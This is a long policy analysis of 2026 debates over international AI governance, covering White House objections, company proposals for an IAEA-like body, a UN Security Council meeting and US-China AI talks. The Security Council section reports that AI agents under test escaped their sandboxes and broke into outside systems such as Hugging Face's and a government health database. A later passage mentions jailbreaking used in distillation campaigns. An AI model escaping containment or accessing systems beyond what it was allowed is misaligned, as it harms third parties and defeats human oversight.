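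**Innovation.** Kratsios compares AI with nuclear power, which he described in New Delhi as a foundation for abundance that the world had abandoned. He also argues that a focus on speculative risks "entrenches incumbents" and shuts developing countries out. The point about incumbents has some merit. As Roytburg observes, a few rich companies can most easily satisfy the kind of extensive testing and verification that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic favor.

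The nuclear comparison is weaker. The main obstacles to nuclear power were construction costs, national licensing and public fear after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, not an international body. The IAEA has a statutory duty to promote nuclear power. A comparable AI disaster could turn the public against AI and hold it back too, so people who want the abundance AI could bring also have a reason to want safety rules. Guterres used the example of aviation, which has grown enormously under common international safety standards. Kratsios conceded in New Delhi that lack of trust limits the adoption of AI in America, and that regulatory frameworks help to earn that trust.

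But aviation regulators write rules for machines whose failures engineers understand well. Nobody understands frontier models to that degree, and a detailed technical standard could be out of date before most countries had ratified it. The premise is therefore a reason to oppose detailed binding rules, but it gives almost no reason to oppose a panel that writes reports.

There is better evidence for the worry that rivals can steer international bodies. At the Security Council debate, China's executive vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, supported a central role for the UN and in the same speech called on countries to reject "high fences around a small yard", a common description of American export controls. China could repeat that demand in any worldwide AI body it belonged to. Ukraine had a similar worry about the scientific panel. According to the United Nations, it abstained because the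 expert Russia nominated manages a leading state-owned bank.

But staying away can make this worse. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump Said at the UN Was Important* (2026), Esther Brimmer, a former assistant secretary of state, gives the example of the UN Human Rights Council, which the United States voted against creating in 2006 and later left twice. In Brimmer's view, that removed a serious diplomatic actor and left the young body to countries that wanted it to fail. The AI Action Plan follows the same reasoning in directing American officials to push back from inside international bodies.

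Taking part in an international body does not guarantee influence over it either. Each country has one vote in the General Assembly, where the United States lost the vote on the panel by 115. In the Security Council, Washington has a veto. Russia complained at the AI debate that Western states were overrepresented on the Council and might use it to lock in their technological lead. Moscow and Washington each suspect that the other side will capture any body that takes up AI, which suggests that a body's design matters more than whether it is international. A body in which the United States could block decisions would address much of Washington's concern about capture.

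In New Delhi, Kratsios said that the four largest American AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026, and that American services beat their competitors at nearly every task. If that is right, a cap on the size of training runs would stop an American company first. The delegate who opposed the UN panel similarly spoke of technologies that will determine strategic competition.

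Which country AI rules would restrict most depends on the rule. Limits on open-weight models would not fall hardest on the leader, and a ban on using AI to make biological weapons would not require either country to give up anything it says it wants. The leader also has the most influence over what the rules contain, and it loses that advantage if others catch up, so a government unsure of keeping its lead might do better to negotiate early.

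The best answer to this is that countries might cheat. Bengio told the Council that AI agreements would need verification technology, as nuclear agreements did, and that researchers were still developing it in both software and hardware. Until they succeed, a strict worldwide limit would be risky for any country that meant to comply, especially the one leading in AI.

**National law.** Kratsios wants regulation specific to particular uses and sectors, and in February 2026 he described a national policy framework that legislators were still developing. Trump also emphasized domestic enforcement in September, saying "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Justice Department. Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, partly agreed with this approach in his 2025 response to Kratsios, saying that regulation stays "in sovereign jurisdictions" while the UN provides platforms for cooperation, according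 to NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*.

AI systems can spread beyond the reach of American law. The Justice Department can prosecute a company in California, but it can do very little about a developer in Hangzhou who publishes the weights of a dangerous model, or about a criminal in a third country who downloads them. After the panel vote, Spain's delegate made the general point that AI creates an interdependence "that demands governance frameworks that no State can build by itself".

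National law is even less adequate for most countries, because they have no frontier developers to regulate. Sierra Leone's foreign minister told the Security Council that a few countries and companies hold immense power over the rest of the world. Kratsios replies that such countries can run American systems on their own soil: "They build it; it's yours." A government that did so could decide how its hospitals use a model, but it would have no say in how the developer trained and tested it. The Trump administration has both developers to regulate and the means to bargain with Beijing. In September 2026 it proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents, which it would not need if national law were enough.

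### What the administration refuses

Centralized control by an international body is the only thing that every version of the White House refusal since September 2025 rules out. No official has suggested an exception, and the premises about rivals and about the leader's burden both support refusing it. An AI agency run by a majority of UN members, with the power to license models or inspect American laboratories, is not achievable under this administration.

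The evidence on binding rules is strong but less direct. The administration has not signed a binding international rule on AI, it did not join the appeal for binding safety measures, and Trump's words to the APEC leaders, taken literally, would exclude such a rule. But Kratsios's sentence at the Security Council, which diplomats still use, is about who exercises control, so it would not exclude a narrow treaty between governments that created no new authority. Trump's offer on biological weapons shows that he does not object to binding treaties in principle. The safest reading is that the White House would refuse any binding rule that restricts what American companies may build, and that nobody has yet tested its response to a narrower one.

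The White House still takes part in some multilateral efforts. It signed a text in New Delhi with China and about 90 others, it runs Pax Silica, and CAISI still works with foreign institutes. Trump has not threatened to leave the UN. Shortly before the "globalist scheme" speech, his administration paid $725 million of what the US owed the UN in overdue contributions, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

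The US vote against the scientific panel is the hardest fact to explain, because the panel has no power, so an objection to binding rules cannot account for it. A better explanation is that Washington objects to permanent UN processes on AI governance, even purely advisory ones, but accepts forums that it leads or that a friendly host convenes to promote the technology. China's presence does not seem to be the deciding factor, since China signed the Delhi Declaration too.

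## Company proposals for a worldwide AI body that includes China

Two of the largest American AI companies were asking for worldwide AI rules while the White House was refusing them. OpenAI went furthest toward including China. In May 2026, OpenAI's Chris Lehane proposed a US-led body with China as a member. He argued that AI goes beyond the usual trade issues and that the United States could use its technological lead to set up the body.

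Lehane offered the IAEA as a model. He also suggested building the body by linking CAISI with AI safety institutes abroad, an idea OpenAI had already raised in Washington, as Claims Journal reported. Linked institutes would compare testing methods, and CAISI already does some of this with friendly countries. The IAEA model would require far more of governments, because the IAEA sends inspectors into other countries under binding agreements. A network of institutes might grow into an inspection body, but Lehane did not explain how.

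### China's place in the plan

OpenAI has moved toward including China in a global AI body. Fortune (2024) reported that in July 2024 Altman called for a US-led coalition to keep authoritarian governments from taking the lead in AI, and warned that China planned to lead the field by 2030. QOSHE's *OpenAI's Altman* (2026) reported that by February 2026 he told the New Delhi summit that the world "urgently" needed to regulate AI and that a body like the IAEA could coordinate the work. Three months later, Lehane named China as a possible member.

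OpenAI's later proposals were less explicit about including China. On 17 June, at a G7 summit lunch in France, Altman suggested an international forum, possibly led by the United States, to set standards for advanced models. He sat next to Trump and was the first chief executive to speak, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea joined the G7 for the discussion, but China did not.

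Altman wrote in the Financial Times on 1 July that the forum would make AI available to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules". China could join on those terms. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reported that he also wanted the forum to act as "a governance mechanism over the labs" and to guard against commercial pressure to race unsafely. He cited aviation safety rules, international financial standards and the IAEA as precedents, and China belongs to the main bodies in all three fields.

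Two weeks later, Lehane (2026) quoted Altman's proposal in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* but did not mention China. He wanted a national law first, as the foundation for a "US-led global AI framework" built on democratic values. The law would draw on statutes in California, New York and Illinois. Their core elements are published risk assessments, reports of serious incidents and independent audits. China's government would find it hard to join a framework based on democratic values, or to adopt a standard that began in American state legislatures.

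Lehane was mainly addressing American lawmakers, which may explain the omission, and he did not withdraw the May proposal. In September, Altman told the UN Security Council that countries that compete and "don't always like each other very much" had cooperated before when a powerful new technology appeared, according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). He was presumably thinking of the United States and China, though he did not name China, which the May proposal had named as a member.

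Anthropic treats China as a rival whose help it may need. The Decoder reads Amodei's June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, as a plan for an alliance of democracies that uses supply chains and export controls to wall itself off from autocracies. But Anthropic has also written, in a report on self-improving AI quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations, that a meaningful pause would require leading labs "in multiple countries" to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. Those countries would have to include China.

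### How the IAEA works

The IAEA grew out of a proposal that President Dwight Eisenhower made to the UN in 1953. Countries would get help with peaceful nuclear technology, and in return they would accept checks that they were not using it for weapons. About 180 countries now belong to the agency, including China, which joined in 1984. All members vote at a yearly conference, but a 35-member Board of Governors makes most of the important decisions. The board sets aside 13 seats, mostly for the countries with the most advanced nuclear technology, so the United States and China both keep a place on it, though neither has a veto. In June 2025 the board found Iran in breach of its obligations by 19 votes to 3, with China voting against.

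Lehane's description of the agency combined two separate jobs. The agency issues safety standards as advice on preventing accidents, and each government decides whether to write them into law. It also runs safeguards, which are legally binding checks that nobody is diverting nuclear material to weapons.

A country without nuclear weapons that has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 must declare all its nuclear material to the agency. Inspectors then visit to check the declaration. They count and weigh the material, seal containers, install cameras and wipe surfaces for traces of undeclared work. They aim to notice quickly if about eight kilograms of plutonium go missing, roughly enough for one bomb. Most countries have also accepted a protocol that gives inspectors access to undeclared sites. If the board finds a breach, it can report the country to the Security Council, where the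 United States and China have vetoes.

The treaty exempts the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France, which already had nuclear weapons when it was written. Each of the five has voluntarily offered the agency a list of civilian sites to inspect, but none allows inspections of its weapons program.

### Testing the analogy

This exemption is the most awkward part of the comparison. The IAEA mainly checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not build them. An AI body that followed this pattern would inspect Canada and Kenya but not the American and Chinese labs that train frontier models. The US and Chinese governments might find such a body easier to join, and it could still slow the spread of dangerous systems. But it would not govern those labs, as Altman's forum was meant to do.

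**What to inspect.** Since a model is a file that people can copy, inspectors would need something else to count or examine.

| Object of inspection | What it could show | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | How much computing power a country has | What the chips are doing, and smuggled chips |
| Large data centers | Whether a very large training run is under way | Smaller runs, or one run split among several sites |
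| Finished models | Dangerous abilities that appear in tests | Abilities that the testers fail to bring out, and hidden models |
| Company records | Whether a developer followed its own safety plan | Whatever the company left out |

Chips are the closest match for uranium because they are physical objects and only a few companies can make the best ones. But if China declared its chips, it would show Washington how well the export controls were working and where the gaps were. Inspectors would also struggle to decide how many chips matter. The amount of plutonium in a bomb changes little from year to year, but developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, so a limit that caught every dangerous training run this year could miss some next year.

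Inspecting finished models would currently require more from American companies than from Chinese ones. Anyone can download and test an open-weight model, as CAISI did with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025. Testing a closed American model before release requires the developer's cooperation, and a foreign inspector would be requesting access to one of the company's most valuable secrets.

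The safety institutes that Lehane wanted to link have some of the skills needed for inspections. China was not among the ten members of the institutes' international network when it began work in November 2024. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which runs the export controls on chips. Chinese officials would have good reason to think that anything a CAISI inspector saw in a Chinese data center could help the department tighten those controls.

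The IAEA reduces this problem by employing its own inspectors, binding them to secrecy, and letting a country object to particular inspectors. An AI body could copy these rules, but it would have more trouble hiring because many of the people who understand frontier models best work for the companies it would inspect.

American law is a further obstacle. OpenAI wants the US government to require testing of the most capable models, partly so that the tests can take place in a classified setting, but in May the administration was preparing an order that emphasized voluntary review. If the government does not require American companies to submit to its own testing, it is unlikely to make them admit inspectors from a body that includes China.

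The IAEA can attract members because it offers help with nuclear medicine, farming and power, and because countries that export reactors and fuel usually insist on safeguards. Altman's forum would offer members a similar bargain, with access to AI in return for following the rules. That access would be very valuable to a country with no frontier developer.

China would gain much less. It has capable models of its own, and what it most wants from the United States is advanced chips, which Washington will not trade for safety commitments. OpenAI could not promise access to American models either. In June 2026, a Commerce Department order restricting foreign access forced Anthropic to briefly withdraw its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, as SiliconANGLE notes. Any offer of access would therefore have to come from the US government.

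China might still join to influence the rules or to make sure that American labs were following them. Its record in the IAEA suggests that it can accept a body that sometimes outvotes it. But no country formally leads the IAEA, and Beijing would probably see a "US-led" body as a demand to accept American rules. Washington, by contrast, fears that rivals will steer international bodies, and an IAEA-style board without vetoes would offer little protection against that.

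### The Security Council meeting of September 2026

The companies took their case to governments on 23 September 2026, at a UN Security Council meeting that France convened. One of Anthropic's founders had spoken to the Council in July 2023 about safety problems and the political power that AI development creates (Clark, 2023, *AI Safety and Corporate Power*). But the 2026 meeting was the Council's first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

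Altman and Amodei were asking for rules against the kind of accident their own companies had already caused. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped their closed test environments and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts open AI models. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached other organizations' systems during similar tests (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). As the Council met, Australia's prime minister revealed that one of OpenAI's agents had got into a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation.

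Amodei proposed that governments first make narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. They would then develop ways to assess frontier models and verify each other's commitments. Finally, they would adopt common testing standards and a worldwide alert system for serious AI incidents. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) lists these as three areas for cooperation, while Roytburg describes them as steps in that order.

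The order makes sense as a way to build trust, since governments would give up little in the first agreements and verification would come before the more demanding commitments. Verification, the second step, is by far the hardest because it raises all the problems of inspection. The alert system is easier because a government can warn others about an accident without letting anyone into a laboratory. Within days of Amodei's speech, Washington and Beijing agreed on a two-country channel for AI incidents without taking the first two steps.

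Altman focused on quick and accurate incident reporting. He wanted a common system for classifying incidents, along with secure channels for governments, technical experts and critical infrastructure operators to share newly found weaknesses. He also asked for common standards for measuring model capabilities. In Xinhua's account of the speech, he did not ask for an inspectorate. His proposals resembled Lehane's idea of linked institutes much more than the IAEA.

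Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, supported shared incident reporting but rejected the companies' frequent argument that they need governments because any developer that slowed down alone would be overtaken by competitors. "They've told us they would slow down if they could," Bengio said. "They can." Altman partly conceded this when he told the Council that OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again. The companies still have a point, since a slowdown by one does not bind the rest, but their ability to slow down alone gives them less of an excuse to wait for a treaty.

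Governments reacted very differently. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reported that Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said the United Kingdom would seek a single set of global safety standards when it chairs the G20 in 2027. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against "digital hegemony" and called for more open-source cooperation and public oversight of technology companies, according to *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (The News International, 2026). Russia's delegate wanted each state to decide on its own controls, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. Russia was closer to the United States than to China on this.

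No Chinese company briefed the Council. The News International's *DeepSeek to brief UN Security Council on AI risks* (2026) had reported that DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, Moonshot, were invited, but the four briefers were Bengio, Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face. Two American companies thus proposed worldwide rules, and none of their Chinese rivals explained which rules it could accept.

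### Whom safety rules would favor

Delangue told the Council that the greatest danger was the "asymmetry of powerful AI", which leaves a few companies and countries with far more of it than everyone else, rather than powerful AI itself. He gave the example of his own staff, who tried to use closed American models to fight off OpenAI's agents. The models' safeguards blocked the attempt, and the staff turned to an open model from China. If worldwide rules had kept that model off the internet, Hugging Face would have lost a tool it needed to defend itself.

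One case cannot show that open models make the world safer overall, because attackers can download them too. OpenAI and Anthropic could also fix this problem by giving trusted defenders fuller access to their models. Delangue supported some rules. He wanted stronger standards for disclosing incidents and suggested requiring companies to share full records of what their agents did, which would expose more of a developer's work than a short incident report would.

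Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, made the same complaint on behalf of countries. He said that measures taken in the name of safety "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg reads this as thinly veiled criticism of either American chip controls or a system that would favor a few top models over open ones. Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026) reported that Dar also supported the China-led initiative for AI cooperation. Pakistan is a founding member of WAICO, China's rival organization.

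The worry fits the history of the IAEA. Many developing countries have long complained that the nuclear treaty lets five powers keep their weapons while all other members submit to inspection. An AI body that let the United States and China keep frontier models but restricted everyone else would invite the same resentment. Altman's promise to share AI with members who follow the rules would only partly address it, because a country given access on those terms could later lose it.

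OpenAI and Anthropic have a commercial interest in such rules. Both sell closed models that compete with cheap open-weight models from China, and both can afford audits and long testing that a small company could not. A forum that made American models available to its members would also bring the two companies customers. At the G7, they proposed sharing some oversight responsibilities with governments, which would give the companies a part in supervising themselves. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends accepting the offer only if government and civil society help set the standards and those standards are enforceable.

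But the commercial motive explains only some of the companies' proposals. Shared incident reporting would have required OpenAI to tell other governments about its own failures, and a ban on AI-designed biological weapons would not protect any company's market. Bengio, who has no AI model to sell, asked for much of the same. Those who objected also had interests, since Hugging Face's business depends on open models and Pakistan had already joined China's organization.

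Whether the rules would entrench large companies depends more on the details than on anyone's motives. Rules that covered only the largest training runs would spare small companies and apply first to the companies proposing them. Requiring a license to release any capable model would be much worse for open developers, because they cannot monitor or withdraw a model after release. Incident reporting would do little to entrench anyone if small companies could report cheaply. The entrenchment objection is therefore strongest against licensing and weakest against the alert system that Amodei and Altman both wanted.

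### The answer from Washington

The White House does not seem to have responded directly to the proposal for a US-led body that includes China. Trump sat beside Altman at the G7 lunch in June when the subject came up. A week later, senior State Department officials rejected a global framework for AI, but they were attacking the UN and China's organization rather than OpenAI's plan.

Kratsios came closest to answering the proposals at the Security Council, where he spoke for the United States at the same meeting as the chief executives. He said that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or to "constrain it with new global governance structure". Taken literally, his statement rules out a US-led body as well as a UN one, though he did not mention American leadership or Chinese membership.

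Kratsios also said that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". This was probably a bigger problem for Amodei than for Altman. Amodei's plan starts with an agreement that every government could sign and leads to verification and worldwide standards, which is the kind of drift Kratsios warned against. Altman's request for shared incident reports would be easier to separate from any larger plan, and the administration had already proposed a version of it to Beijing.

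## The Beijing summit of May 2026 and the agreement to hold AI talks

Trump and Xi did not discuss AI in depth when they met in South Korea in October 2025, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. By May 2026, American officials were planning regular talks with Beijing about AI risks, although the White House had not softened its position on global governance. The officials had changed their minds after the arrival of a new AI model, largely because they worried about how it might affect banks.

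### Mythos and the payment system

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Mythos had discovered previously unknown software flaws and that it would not release the model generally. The same ability could help attackers find flaws to exploit, so Anthropic gave Mythos to selected organizations, through a project called Glasswing, to let them fix their systems before attackers had a similar tool. By July the project had grown to 150 organizations in 15 countries. Anthropic included no Chinese institutions, and Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access, as MacCarthy and Schonander recount.

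American banks had worried for years about an outage in the Federal Reserve's payment systems, and Mythos made the worry urgent. One of those systems, Fedwire, moved more than $283 trillion in the first quarter of 2026, in transfers averaging over $5 million each. Private alternatives cannot carry that much. *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) reports that the banks' warnings led Bessent to seek a larger role in AI policy. In April he met Jerome Powell, then Federal Reserve chair, and the heads of the largest banks to discuss Mythos. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that by mid-May the Treasury was working with the 11 largest banks on repairs and planned to do the same with smaller ones.

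Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) notes that David Sacks, who had run AI policy at the White House, moved to an advisory council in March. His move also left room for Bessent to take over the subject. Bessent then pushed the administration away from its hands-off approach and helped shape an executive order, signed in June, that set up voluntary reviews of advanced models.

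Repairing American banks does not require talking to China. But Anthropic could keep Mythos from criminals only until someone else had a similar model, and Singer expected Chinese models to reach comparable abilities soon. Most Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so a Chinese equivalent might be free for anyone to download.

In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society says Chinese officials first treated Mythos as American hype or a pretext for shutting China out. They later worried that American firms would build powerful hacking tools, deny China access to them, and leave Chinese telecom networks and logistics exposed. Both governments therefore feared similar attacks, and Beijing also had to consider that the attacker might be American.

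### The dispute over distillation

How quickly Chinese developers can match a model like Mythos depends partly on distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. This costs far less than developing the same abilities from scratch. Companies often distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but American developers forbid competitors to distill theirs.

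In February 2026, OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distilling its models. Anthropic then said that DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, MiniMax and Moonshot, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, according to The Next Web. Kratsios took up the complaint in a White House memo on 23 April, three weeks before the summit. He wrote that the campaigns used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" to avoid detection and used jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions) to expose proprietary information, according to Asia Times. On 22 April, a House committee had advanced a bill that would authorize sanctions on the companies responsible, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026). On 24 April, the State Department told its diplomats to raise the matter with foreign governments.

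Xiao Qian, a specialist in AI and security at Tsinghua University in Beijing, defended distillation in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*, published the day the memo came out. She pointed out that the technique is common, its legal status is unclear, and American firms have used similar methods on each other. In her view, Washington had turned a technical dispute into a security issue because the Chinese were catching up. She is right that the technique is common, but this does not answer the complaint about fake accounts. The American figures show how heavily Chinese developers queried Claude, but not how much of their models' ability came from doing so.

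The dispute gave Washington a grievance of its own alongside Beijing's complaint about chips, so both sides now had a reason to steer the talks away from safety. It also made American concerns about proliferation more urgent, because a distilled model can acquire a stronger model's skills without its safeguards. If distillation works as well as the American companies say, withholding a dangerous model from the public would protect banks for only a few months.

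### From the leak to the summit

On 6 May the Wall Street Journal disclosed a plan for recurring talks on three risks: models that behave unexpectedly, autonomous weapons, and attacks by non-state groups using open-source tools. Earlier that week, according to Reuters, Trump had said he would remind Xi that the United States was ahead in AI. When reporters asked about the plan, China's foreign ministry said only that the two sides were in touch about the visit and that it had nothing specific to release. Fudan University took this as a hint that diplomats on both sides were pushing AI as a key item, but that seems to read too much into a routine answer.

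As American officials prepared to discuss AI safety practices with Beijing, the administration was still arguing about what safety rules to have at home. Kevin Hassett, Trump's economic adviser, had suggested that the government approve frontier models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which opposes heavy regulation of AI, responded that "China must be cheering", as Mitchell (2026) reported in *AI Race May Be on the Docket for Trump's Meeting With Xi*.

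Bessent announced the talks on 14 May, the first day of the summit, in an interview recorded in Beijing. "The two AI superpowers are going to start talking," he said. The two countries would set up a "protocol" on best practices to keep powerful models from non-state actors. CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026) reports that he said the talks were possible "because we are in the lead", and that he doubted they would be happening if China had the same lead. On the flight home, Trump said that he and Xi had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails".

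Bessent's protocol was much narrower than the leaked plan, omitting autonomous weapons and models that behave unexpectedly. Starting with terrorists and criminals was convenient because neither government had to discuss its own conduct. But the protocol left out attacks by governments, which each side has long accused the other of carrying out.

It also raised the issue of open weights. A government that wants to keep powerful models from non-state groups has to stop developers from publishing them, or make sure the published versions are safe, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. MacCarthy and Schonander warn that China would see pressure over open models as an attempt to hold back its industry. The pressure would also be at odds with America's AI Action Plan, which encourages open models. They suggest that the two countries instead work together to make open models more secure. This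 is a sensible research topic, but it would not soon achieve what Bessent promised.

Lawder reported that Bessent told CNBC the United States would put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into AI and "roll those out to the world". The administration evidently did not object to worldwide AI practices as long as they were American and no international body wrote them.

### What each government put in writing

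The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit, published on 17 May, does not mention AI. It covers Iran, North Korea, rare earths, beef, poultry, 200 Boeing aircraft and at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases. It calls two new boards, for trade and for investment, the "cornerstone" of the agreement. Yet Bessent had ranked the AI protocol alongside the trade and investment talks as one of the summit's three most important achievements.

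China confirmed the AI talks on 19 May, when a journalist asked about them at the foreign ministry's daily briefing. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said the leaders had "constructive exchanges" on AI and agreed to a dialogue between the two governments. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) gives the whole announcement in two sentences.

| | Bessent's remarks in May | White House fact sheet, 17 May | Chinese foreign ministry, 19 May |
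|---|---|---|---|
| AI talks | Announced | Not mentioned | Announced |
| Purpose | Keep powerful models from non-state groups | None given | Promote AI development and improve its governance |
| A protocol | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Starting date | Within four to eight weeks | None given | None given |

The two governments had agreed to hold talks, but there is no sign that they had agreed on an agenda. China's wording put development before governance and did not mention danger, and it was close to what China had used before Geneva. The "protocol" appears only in American remarks. Bessent described it as still to be set up, and neither government published a text.

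The White House did not explain the omission. The fact sheet's title refers to deals for "American Workers, Farmers, and Industry", and AI talks may not have fitted that theme. The administration may also have preferred not to advertise the talks to Republicans who distrust China. Beijing was not much keener to publicise them at first. Foreign Minister Wang Yi briefed reporters on the summit's results on 15 May, and the summary of his remarks in *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (Harding, 2026) includes nothing on AI. Neither government had an official document to hold the other to.

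### The American argument about talking

Most Americans who favored talks wanted a narrow agenda. Singer proposed starting with how each country tests models for extreme risks. Unlike car crash tests, AI tests are new and mostly unstandardized, and a model can change after release as its developer updates it and users discover what it can do. American and Chinese specialists could compare how they organize "red teams", the people who try to make a model misbehave before its release. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* suggested biological weapons as another possible first topic, since neither government wants a model to help a small group make one.

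CNAS wanted Trump to go further by having experts from both countries work on AI in nuclear operations, as a follow-up to the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons. Andy Kim, a Democratic senator and former diplomat, told Semafor that he was open to talks but needed to see the details.

Senator Blumenthal's fear of intellectual property theft is the most concrete objection to such meetings. Singer proposes limiting what the Americans share. They should not pass on specialist biological knowledge or explain how they try to get models to disclose sensitive data, and the government should check its plans with the companies that own the secrets. These limits would not remove the risk. But if the American accusations in the distillation dispute are right, Chinese developers extracted what they wanted through ordinary customer accounts, and a meeting of officials would add little to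 that.

A second objection is that China will not keep its word. Harding, an analyst at the conservative Heritage Foundation, expects China to keep hacking American infrastructure whatever the leaders agree. MacCarthy and Schonander reply that talks need not depend on promises. They want each country to describe the risks it sees and the measures it takes, and to adopt only measures it would want anyway. A country would then gain very little by cheating. But since neither country would have to do anything it was not already willing to do, the talks could improve safety only through what the two sides learned from each other. They would also do nothing about the hacking Harding expects, because Bessent's protocol did not cover attacks by governments.

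The sharpest disagreement was about chips. McGuire, the former Biden official who suspects Beijing of using safety talks to obtain technology, still supports narrow talks but wants to combine them with tighter controls on chips. He argues that a larger US lead would let Washington write the AI rules it thinks best and then press China to adopt them. In a paper released during the summit, Anthropic made the related argument that if Chinese models catch up, companies in both countries will rush out products with less testing, and both governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind.

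Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at the consulting firm DGA Group, replied that the United States could not publicly attribute Chinese progress to theft and loopholes and then expect a frank technical discussion. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations went further. He called the export controls "an act of aggression" and suggested that Washington consider loosening them in exchange for a safety pact. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* describes both positions.

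The sale of Nvidia's H200, the company's second most powerful AI chip, complicates both sides' case. During the May summit, news came out that Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each. Bessent said he knew nothing about it. By 25 May, Nvidia had not delivered any, according to Fudan University, partly because Beijing disliked the American conditions, which included a share of the revenue and testing in the United States. China was therefore getting permission to buy some advanced chips without offering anything on safety, and was in no hurry to use that permission. This weakens the idea that Washington could trade chips at this level for Chinese safety commitments. China might still bargain for better chips, which Washington still refused to sell.

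Bessent's argument that the American lead made talks possible depends on how large the lead was. He said the Chinese were "substantially behind". Fudan University responded by citing Stanford's *AI Index*, which showed the best American model only 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026 on Arena, a ranking based on which chatbot's answers people prefer. But people's preferences are a poor measure of hacking ability, and the figure predates the Mythos announcement. The American lead was probably larger in hacking, the field that worried both governments most.

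Lee's account of Chinese fears partly supports Bessent, since China was worried about a tool that only Americans had. But a bigger American lead might not always make Beijing more cooperative, because a country that is too far behind may decide that safety rules are a way to keep it behind.

### What Chinese experts asked for

Chinese scholars published a good deal about the talks around the time of the summit. They do not speak for the government, but officials read their work, and their conditions for the talks are more detailed than anything Beijing has announced.

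In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao argued that the idea of a race rewards speed over safety and leads each government to see even the other's precautions as hostile. She thought a broad agreement was unrealistic, so she proposed comparing safety tests, agreeing on terms and holding exercises in which officials practice responding to an AI failure that looks like an attack. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, she made it a condition that Washington stop treating China "exclusively as a strategic rival". By September she had made this more specific, asking both governments in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a meeting, and to make sure that researchers who took part would not have trouble traveling later.

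The request about sanctions would be hard for any American administration to accept in full, because Beijing could keep postponing a meeting to hold off restrictions. If it applies only to the timing of one meeting, the request is ordinary diplomatic courtesy. Xiao also criticized her own side, Beijing, for not publishing an agenda and so letting the Americans set most of it.

Sun Chenghao, her colleague at Tsinghua, wanted to build on the nuclear statement. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (2026), he proposed asking Britain, France and Russia to adopt it and taking it to the UN. He also suggested that specialists break down a nuclear crisis into its separate decisions and work out where AI adds danger. But he advised against rushing into substantive military talks, because neither country would reveal enough about its forces. For the near term he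 preferred civilian subjects, including unemployment caused by AI and the use of AI to forecast disasters. Washington could discuss these easily, though they have little to do with keeping powerful models from criminals.

Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, who wanted any exchange to run both ways, set the firmest limits. In *Shared safety responsibility*, Cai (2026) rejected "intrusive audits of model weights, training data or core engineering parameters" and said one country's test results could not serve as an international standard. These limits would rule out most of an inspection body's work and, at least for China, Bessent's plan to roll out American practices to the world. She added that safety should not become an excuse to restrict open-source models, and that the UN and developing countries must have a part in AI governance.

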